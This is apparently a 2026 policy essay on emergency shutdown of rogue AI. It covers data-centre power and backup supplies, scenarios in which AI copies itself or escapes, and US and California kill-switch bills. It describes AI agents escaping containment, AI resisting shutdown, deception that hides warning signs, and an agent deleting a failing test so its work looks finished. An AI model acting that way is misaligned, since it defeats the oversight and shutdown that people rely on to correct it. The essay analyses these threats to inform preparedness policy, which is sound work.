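The hardware running an agent is hard to find because running a model takes far less compute than training it. An agent might therefore be running at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those where a company could have trained it. A register of only the largest data centres would miss many of these sites.

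Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity law wasn't written for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer, or for a computer in one building endangering people thousands of miles away. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited. Colgan and colleagues still think the courts are the realistic route if private firms won't act, though they call the grid a weak backstop at best.

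The federal government has been using its emergency powers over electricity to free up power for other customers without stopping data centres from computing. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the Energy Department was letting grid operators direct large customers, including data centres, to switch to their own generators during heat waves. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, described a similar order in October.

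Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, ran on backup power for several days after a substation fire in the summer of 2025, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 12 data centre projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, plan to rely mainly on power generated on site. A small off-grid data centre in Virginia switched to diesel when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July.

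Stopping the machines requires cutting both the main power supply and the backup. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this would also stop any other important computing in the building, so it recommends keeping AI chips separate. In a colocation centre, the other computers might hold a hospital's records. Staff could instead unplug only the AI servers, with cameras to confirm it, but officials would then need a willing operator or a court order.

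Cutting off a very large data centre can also endanger the grid. Some now draw more than a gigawatt, and Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) warns that losing such a large customer unexpectedly makes the grid less reliable. The laboratory cites a prediction that data centres will account for 12% of US electricity demand in 2028, up from 4% in 2024. A government that wanted to halt them all would need a plan to shut them down in stages.

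Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals settle who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a similar gap between the duty to stop an AI and the means of doing so. The law could require a private company to maintain a switch and let a regulator order the company to use it, so the government wouldn't have to own one. The company would have to verify that the order was genuine and that the sender had authority to give it, since an impostor could otherwise take over the system. Both the checks and the switch would have to work independently of the AI.

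Colgan and colleagues describe problems without proposing remedies, but much of what they describe looks fixable without new chips. Congress could let a named official order a building's operator to shut down particular servers, including their backup power, subject to quick court review. Operators could keep someone on call and practise the shutdown once a year. An optimist who has accepted a narrow emergency statute should find these additions easy to accept, and the statute might have no effect without them.

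### Four kinds of emergency

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), switching off a dangerous system works if people notice the danger in time, trace it to machines they can reach, and stop those machines without creating a worse hazard. How far these conditions hold depends mostly on where the AI is running and who controls the hardware.

A shutdown is most likely to work against a single system in known data centres. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider this relatively straightforward technically. It covers Brown's scenario, once officials have found the building, and the case pessimists worry about most, in which an unreleased model escapes its developer's control inside the developer's own data centres. But the shutdown has to be fast. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device, and that cutting the power probably won't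 work if an agent can settle elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order. According to Axios, OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". That would remove the human delay, but also the chance for a person to recognise a false alarm.

Even a fast shutdown may not undo what the AI has started. If it has already sent instructions that people or other software are following, somebody has to find and cancel those instructions too.

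Once copies of an AI are running on many machines, the chances of stopping them are much worse. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis think tracking them down could be "effectively impossible". Vermeer, the RAND scientist who considers a global cutoff almost impossible, argued in a November 2025 RAND paper that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread around the world. Drastic measures might slow the copies, but they would severely disrupt essential services and wouldn't be fully effective, because the internet has too many redundant routes. People could also release a specialised AI to hunt the first one, but nobody knows whether that would work, and they might lose control of the second AI too.

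Buterin's soft pause would be more useful here than a targeted order because nobody would have to find the copies. Some could still survive on hardware without the trusted chip, though they would probably run slowly. The soft pause doesn't exist yet, so for now the best protection is to prevent the copying. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments improve the security of model weights.

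Optimists can fairly say that no AI agent has fully escaped. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, writes that agents have broken into other people's systems and out of their own restricted environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major incidents of agents evading containment and argues against calling them "rogue" because the word makes software sound like a person. But the label makes little difference to the preparations, because an agent that copies itself widely after a badly written instruction is as hard to find as one that is trying to escape.

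After an open-weight release, a shutdown achieves very little. A government could order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running the model, but this would deter casual users and hardly hinder determined ones. The danger can also grow after the release, as Holden Karnofsky, a proponent of if-then commitments, argues about stolen weights in his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*. People can make an existing model more capable with better fine-tuning and tools, without another expensive training run. Evaluators might therefore pass a model that crosses the trigger a year later, when nobody can recall it. A halt could delay a more capable successor, but resilience would help much more against the released model.

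A US statute has no direct effect on a dangerous system that belongs to a foreign developer. Colgan and colleagues leave international coordination out of their study. A treaty would help, as would fitting chips with the right mechanism before export. Without either, the US could still try sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers will deter each other from seizing AI dominance by threatening to disable each other's projects. Such threats need no new enforcement capacity, but an attack on a rival's data centre could start a war.

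It would be less dangerous for the other government to stop its own company. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The Chinese government might act on an American warning if it believed the evidence, so a hotline and an agreed way of sharing test results could be among the cheapest useful preparations.

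| Emergency | What a halt could do | What has to exist beforehand | How it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system in known data centres | Stop it | A list of sites, legal power over backup supplies, regular practice | The AI copies itself before the order arrives |
| Copies on many machines | Slow them by stopping large hardware | Worldwide chip licences | Copies survive on consumer machines or in countries that stay out |
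| Open-weight release | Delay more capable successors | Control over large training runs | People keep using the copies they have |
| Foreign developer | Depends on the other government | A treaty, a hotline, or chips fitted before export | The other government refuses or suspects a trick |

### Whether the warning would come in time

A halt that works perfectly can still start too late. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, against people who want to pause AI eventually, but not yet. They often say that better AI would be available for safety research during a later pause, that advocates should save the limited political support for pausing, or that the public would turn against AI safety if an early pause looked unnecessary.

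Grace replies that nobody can stop AI at exactly the moment they choose, because stopping takes a while and the danger grows in the meantime. She thinks some models are already somewhat dangerous and that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are. By the time people are confident, it will be very late to begin. She also thinks one pause would make later pauses easier, because the machinery would exist and people would have seen that pausing was possible.

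Standby capacity partly addresses this by shortening the time a government needs to act. Suppose a dangerous system appears six months after the first clear warning. A government that needs two years to prepare would be too late, while one that already has a list of data centres, a statute and trained staff might act within weeks. A commenter on Grace's post made much the same argument, saying that the best time for a pause was probably more than a year away but that good plans for verifying one urgently would make a quick stop more achievable, even if nobody had used the machinery.

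However, the years of preparation also count against the proposal. A chip scheme that takes years to spread through the world's data centres would offer no protection if Christiano is right that AI systems could take over within a year. Someone who shares his view should start with what could be ready in months, mainly emergency legislation and arrangements with the operators of known data centres.

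There might also be no clear warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven indicators to watch for, including scheming, deception, manipulation and attempts to avoid shutdown. These are worth monitoring, but an AI that was very good at deception would show fewer signs of it, so a system that shows no signs could be either safe or very dangerous. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that AI might pass an unforeseen threshold and improve suddenly, in which case faster ways to shut down servers would be only "a minor palliative".

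A capable AI may also have a reason to resist being shut down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, sets out the usual argument that almost any goal gives a system an incentive to stay on, because it can't achieve most goals once it is switched off. A policy of shutting down systems that test as dangerously capable could therefore fail, because a system capable enough to trigger the policy may also be capable enough to prevent the shutdown. Conitzer explores giving AI the goal of being shut down, so that a dangerously capable system would switch itself off, but he doesn't claim that this would certainly work.

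Pessimists would naturally demand an earlier trigger, based on what a model can do rather than on harm it has already caused. That would produce more false alarms, and optimists like this kind of trigger least. The two sides could partly reconcile this by matching the response to the evidence. After a worrying test result, officials might be allowed to stop one project for two weeks while they investigate, and they could do anything wider only after a demonstrated loss of control. The damage from a false alarm would then be much smaller than the $2 trillion in the insurance example. This wouldn't satisfy someone who expects that the world couldn't recover from the first serious failure.

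### Whether anyone would give the order

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal authority to fire Sam Altman, but pressure from employees and investors brought him back within days. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* treats this as a test case for shutting down a dangerous AI. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the deal would have collapsed without Altman. Shutting down a widely used AI would likewise cost identifiable people a great deal of money, while the benefit would be protection from a disaster that might never have happened.

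The essay gives other examples of people who waited too long. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite explicit warnings about the cold. The mayor of New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation only a day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people couldn't leave.

The OpenAI case is weaker evidence than it looks. The essay itself quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who concluded from interviews on both sides that the dispute was about control, not safety. A reader objected that the board had some support at first and lost it when it couldn't give a good reason for its decision. If so, a shutdown will hold when the people ordering it can explain why, which is an argument for a published trigger. The US government also didn't hesitate to restrict Anthropic's models in June, though that order applied to only one company, and many customers could presumably switch to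 a rival.

Officials will probably become more reluctant to shut AI down as more people depend on it. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than operators can protect themselves against the risks. If a shutdown were certain to cause a failure at the water company, an official facing a possible AI disaster may well wait for more evidence. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* recommends keeping AI that might need shutting down out of critical systems, which already looks hard to do. The paper also recommends not letting the economy depend on a single model, which Narayanan and Kapoor would support for their own reasons.

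The essay also recommends having an independent body decide when to use the capacity, with unambiguous criteria and regular rehearsals. The body would be modelled on the range safety officer, who can destroy a rocket that goes off course. Rehearsals matter because even a simple shutdown can go wrong. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after release, then accidentally put it back online a week later during testing.

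Under Buterin's three-signature rule, hesitation causes a halt instead of preventing one. Officials would probably come to sign out of habit, but a frightened official could at least force a halt by not signing.

Legal obstacles, delay and officials' reluctance could all reduce the share of the loss that readiness would avert. Suppose a halt could work in half of all emergencies, comes in time in 40% of those, and then averts half the loss. Readiness then averts 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, as in the insurance example. If delay and reluctance cut the chance of a timely halt to 12%, readiness averts only 3%, and the capacity is worth buying only for someone who puts the danger above 4%, compared with 0.5% before. If the chance of a timely halt fell to 8%, the capacity wouldn't be worth buying however high the danger. If better law and regular practice raised that chance to 80%, the break-even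 point would fall to about 0.2%. These figures are invented, and they assume that officials always order a halt eventually and pay its full cost. But they suggest that legal drafting and drills, which cost very little, could affect the value of the capacity as much as expensive hardware.

### Whether standby becomes an excuse

Pessimists also worry that a government with enforcement capacity in reserve could tell anyone who wants restrictions now that it is ready to act, and then do nothing for years.

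Karnofsky considered a version of this objection in *We're Not Ready*, while promoting companies' promises to pause under stated conditions. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now, because protective measures such as good security could take years and nobody could say how long alignment would take. But he thought conditional pauses could win much broader support, even from people who care more about staying ahead of other countries. He later made a similar argument for if-then commitments.

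He accepted that governments might treat the companies' promises as sufficient, but he thought the risk was fairly low. If there were strong support for tougher rules, legislators would treat the promises as a minimum, and if there weren't, a conditional pause would be much better than nothing.

Anthropic's later decision to drop its commitment to pause strengthens the objection. Anyone who had relied on that commitment as a reason not to legislate had lost time and was left with neither the commitment nor a law. A statute would be harder to abandon because legislators would have to repeal it in public, but they could also keep it without providing enough staff to enforce it.

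The best reply is that the political will for a proper halt doesn't exist yet, and a pessimist who refuses anything less than an immediate halt may end up with neither the halt nor the means to impose one later. Karnofsky also feared that a badly designed early pause might bind only some countries, or end in the kind of sudden jump that Matthew Barnett described. If nothing terrible had happened by then, the advocates would seem to have raised a false alarm. Someone who wants to halt AI as early as possible still has reason to prepare first, although Grace would say that pausing is the best preparation.

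Building the capacity doesn't rule out acting early. Karnofsky points out that agreeing that certain conditions would justify a pause doesn't mean agreeing that nothing else would. But this flexibility makes the bargain less attractive to optimists, and a promise not to press for earlier restrictions would turn the standby power into the excuse that pessimists fear. As a compromise, the statute might let the regulator order a halt only under the stated conditions, while leaving pessimists free to campaign for Congress to go further. It could also set dates for completing the list of data centres and holding the first drill, so that pessimists would soon find out whether the government was actually preparing.

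## Emergency shutdown bills and who has supported them

Congress already has a bill that resembles such a statute. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. If dormant enforcement capacity is common ground, the bill should draw support from people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe as well as people who fear one.

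Kevin Frazier and Lisa Klaassen warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it "dangerously unclear" who decides to use them, what they shut off, and when using them is justified. The Lieu–Moran bill is fairly clear about who decides but less clear about the other two.

### What the bill would shut off

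The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that run an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, and offer it to others through an online service or something similar. A company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

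Probably only a handful of companies qualify, which should ease fears that safety rules will crush small developers. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be at most 1% of a covered company's revenue.

The $100 million threshold is the same one that quickly became outdated in California's SB-1047. Lieu and Moran's bill would require the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. These updates would keep the law current, but would also let an agency extend it to more companies without a vote in Congress.

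The biggest gap is models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, yet the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to it.

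The sponsors have a partial defence. The agent also used OpenAI's existing GPT model, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and the department could argue that a test stops being "structured" once the agents leave the controlled environment. A judge might accept that argument, but one more sentence in the bill would settle the question, and pessimists have the most reason to ask for it.

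The bill would probably also miss the firm in the Brown University scenario, which is mid-sized and doesn't offer its agent to anyone else.

A covered company would have to keep the ability to stop running the model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving a service that depends on the model to an earlier version. None of the required abilities concerns training, so a company could probably obey a shutdown order fully while training a successor. The bill therefore offers far less than what MIRI means by an off switch.

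The power over individual accounts could trouble civil libertarians. A company must be able to suspend any user whom it or the department identifies as a risk, even if the risk is only a breach of the company's terms of service. The department could order a suspension only after an incident, and only in proportion to it. Even so, the bill ought to require that the user be connected to the incident.

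The bill doesn't settle whether the duty to keep a shutdown ability would in effect ban open-weight models. CISA would have to consider how developers share their weights when it updates the definitions, so an optimist who cares about open models would be trusting CISA to avoid such a ban. Rep. Ted Lieu may not want one. In an August interview that his office posted, he named "advanced closed-weight models" as the reason for urgency.

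All of this depends on the company being able and willing to act. If it isn't, the bill provides for fines and lawsuits, but no way to cut off a data centre.

### When the department could act

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds, and none of them counts during structured testing:

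- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

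An optimist can accept the thresholds for deaths and damage fairly easily, because they are numbers somebody can check. The definition of loss of control is much vaguer. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised it for Reuters as a risky action that the developer didn't intend, but the bill doesn't require the action to be risky. Its examples, which only illustrate the definition, include an AI that gains access to its own weights without permission and one that disregards instructions in a high-stakes setting. Read literally, the definition would cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its program look finished.

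The order would have to be proportionate, so a fault like that would presumably not justify one. But an official who wanted to punish a company could still cite the fault as a legal ground. The Pentagon, for example, made considerable progress against Anthropic by relying on the single word "manipulate".

The bill is also stricter than its supporters suggest, because it lets the government act only after an incident has occurred. Credible risk comes up only in the part about what abilities companies should maintain. Yet Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", and the sponsors' announcement likewise describes a power over systems that "can cause" such harm.

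The difference is smaller than it sounds, since an AI can resist a shutdown or hide something before it has hurt anybody. But an alarming laboratory test result wouldn't be enough, and many pessimists would want to act on one.

### Who decides, and for how long

One cabinet member would decide. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need approval from them or from a judge.

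The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A request for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court. That court was slow to rule on Anthropic's supply-chain designation.

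The bill sets no time limit on an order and doesn't say what would end one, so a shutdown could last as long as the department wanted unless a court or Congress stepped in. Optimists would probably consider this the bill's worst fault, although an expiry date would easily fix it.

The fines are small for the largest developers. The maximum for defying an order is $20 million a day, while a company that earns $10 billion a year from a model would lose about $27 million in revenue for each day of a complete shutdown, or roughly $190 million over the seven days it might wait for the department's answer. Defying the order could therefore cost less than complying. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company would find a court order harder to ignore.

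The bill requires more openness than the Commerce Department showed in its private letter of June 2026. A company under an order would have to tell its users about it as far as practicable, and the department would have to report each order and the finding behind it to Congress. But the bill sets no date for that report, and it exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests.

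### Supporters and opponents

Five groups endorsed the bill in the sponsors' announcement: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. All of them campaign on the dangers of advanced AI, and none is an AI developer, trade association or civil-liberties group. OpenAI didn't immediately respond when a reporter asked about the bill, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

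Some of the supporters' arguments are still aimed at optimists. Mark Beall, who heads the AI Policy Network, compared shutdown controls to the brakes that make it possible to drive fast. He expects developers with good controls to release products sooner and win customers from rivals. Moran said that AI is going to keep advancing, "and it should". Neither argument depends on believing in a catastrophe. But if Beall is right about customers, companies have a commercial reason to build these controls without a law, and some already sell them. His argument therefore supports building the controls much more than it supports giving the government power to order their use.

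ControlAI endorsed the bill as a first step. Connor Leahy, its US executive director, called it "a great step in the right direction" and said that more work was needed to address the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. ControlAI's earlier proposal, *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, gives an idea of the later steps. The group wanted companies and governments to have kill switches, and suggested an international one that world leaders could use together. It also wanted regular drills, such as a five-minute shutdown of all advanced AI services every six months, and a cap on computing power that it thought would leave 99% of AI development unaffected.

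An optimist could reasonably accept the drills, because they would interrupt service for only ten minutes a year and show whether the switches worked. But the cap would restrict people from the first day. An optimist who supported the Lieu–Moran bill as a final settlement would therefore be agreeing to something different from what ControlAI endorsed.

The most visible opposition was to John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, a Senate bill that would have required developers to install a way for people to shut their systems down. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent for the bill in September. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, as any single senator can under that procedure. According to the article, Paul said that Congress could kill innovation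 if it acted in haste before anyone understood the technology.

The conservative site Townhall sided with Paul in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026). It had already attacked the House bill in July, when Charles (2026) warned in the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, because the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred, but the bill's loose definition of loss of control and lack of a time limit give the complaint some basis.

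Bill Gates objects on different grounds. According to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, he told NBC News that AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and that the debate shows how "nontechnical" some people are. He would prefer mandatory monitoring. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would go some way towards this by directing the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for identifying AI agents, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access.

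Gates prefers a permanent duty to a dormant power, which counts against the insurance argument's assumption that optimists will find the dormant power easier to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly support audits and reporting but propose no power to halt anything. If Gates is right about today's systems, that is a good argument against using a kill switch now but a weaker one against preparing it.

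The Lieu–Moran bill is still in the House Homeland Security Committee. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Congress had no timetable for voting on Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills, from Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley. Lieu wants his own bill to pass before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will have more influence because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and their party will control both chambers. President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, although AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties sometimes work together.

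### Shutdown powers inside larger packages

California's proposal combines a shutdown power with many permanent rules. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that draw on advice from four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models throughout training, development and deployment. State officials could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown.

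The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). An optimist may prefer this to the federal version, since a refusal is easier to prove than an AI's unintended goal, and a cooperative company would have little reason to fear a shutdown. A pessimist will worry that officials will lose time finding out whether the company is refusing or just slow.

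Several of California's everyday rules would make the emergency power more useful. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their large models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. The federal bill also allows 15 days, so the department might first hear about a loss of control two weeks after the company did.

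The experts also recommend that the state consider assigning auditors to judge whether a model is dangerous, instead of letting AI companies choose whom to hire. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with them.

The power to cap AI self-improvement is harder to classify because officials could hold it in reserve for years or use it immediately. Unless the legislature sets a condition for using it, officials will decide how long it stays dormant.

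Safety advocates welcomed the plan, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with legislators to enact "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Anthropic's global affairs chief said the company was encouraged to see the report advance the discussion of issues such as independent evaluation, but this doesn't commit Anthropic to supporting a state-run shutdown power.

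Congress could still override parts of the plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on overseeing advanced AI, would have stopped states from adding obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California might then have kept its emergency power but lost the reports and audits that officials would use to decide when to invoke it. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has since proposed preserving stronger state laws. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards.

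The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, also relies mostly on rules that apply every day. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The government could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas CISA would have to write the kill-switch rules within 90 days. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, AI may outperform the best human researchers before the evaluators start work.

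| Proposal | Applies every day | Waits for an emergency or an official decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut down; incident reports within 15 days | Order to limit or shut down one company's system |
| California's recommendations | Baseline standards; independent testing; incident reports within 48 hours; proof that shutdown works | Shutdown order if a company refuses to act; cap on self-improvement |
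| SAFE AI Act draft | Evaluators inside companies; liability | Blocking dangerous models; limits on the growth of capabilities |

Judged on dormancy, the Lieu–Moran bill is the best of the three for an optimist, but the other two should be better at detecting an emergency. Lieu seems to recognise this weakness in his bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that he is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

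### What voters say

The sponsors of the Kill Switch Act cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. Their announcement doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size. From their description, the question was about companies' ability to shut down their models. Voters may be less enthusiastic about letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown, especially if the Secretary is from the other party.

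Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Newsweek that 81% of voters in his group's pre-election poll wanted candidates who "support AI safety". He didn't give the sample or the full question. Since hardly anyone opposes safety, the figure is weak evidence of support for shutdown powers.

Frazier and Klaassen summarise a poll, reported by Politico in September, in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity" and half said that development should pause.

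Together with the 86%, this gives some support to the idea of building first and deciding later. If both figures applied to the same population, at least 36% of people (86% minus 50%) would want a guaranteed shutdown capability without wanting a pause today, and the bargain needs their support. But the polls asked different questions, one of voters and the other of all adults, so 36% is only a rough guide. Neither figure shows how many people would still support the capability after hearing what it costs or how someone could misuse it.

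### Two parties and two camps

Bipartisan sponsorship is weaker evidence for the bargain than it looks, because opinions about AI risk don't follow party lines. Kennedy and Paul are both Republicans. Lieu and Moran belong to different parties, but both support the bill, arguing that people must keep control of AI.

The most widely accepted principle is that a company selling a powerful AI system should be able to switch it off. Lieu, Moran, Kennedy and Newsom all accept this, and most voters seem to as well. Even so, Paul blocked a bill that would have required this ability, and Montana's legislators removed a similar duty for power plants. There is less agreement that a government official should be able to order a shutdown. Anthropic accepted something close to this in June when it asked for a fair statutory process for blocking unsafe releases, but the Lieu–Moran bill covers systems already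 in use.

There is hardly any agreement on the details. The federal bill would give shutdown power to Homeland Security after an incident, California would give it to state officials after a refusal, and ControlAI wants world leaders to have it too. Even people who support the same bill describe its trigger differently. The phrase "kill switch" is popular partly because it can refer to any of these proposals.

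The Lieu–Moran bill leaves room for the two camps to trade concessions. Optimists could ask for orders that expire after 60 days and for a definition of loss of control that requires serious danger. Pessimists could ask the sponsors to cover unreleased models and to shorten the reporting deadline to 48 hours. The resulting law would still be narrow, and it would come close to passing Narayanan and Kapoor's test for an ordinary intervention. If they or a large AI developer endorsed that text, it would be much better evidence of common ground than one sponsor from each party.
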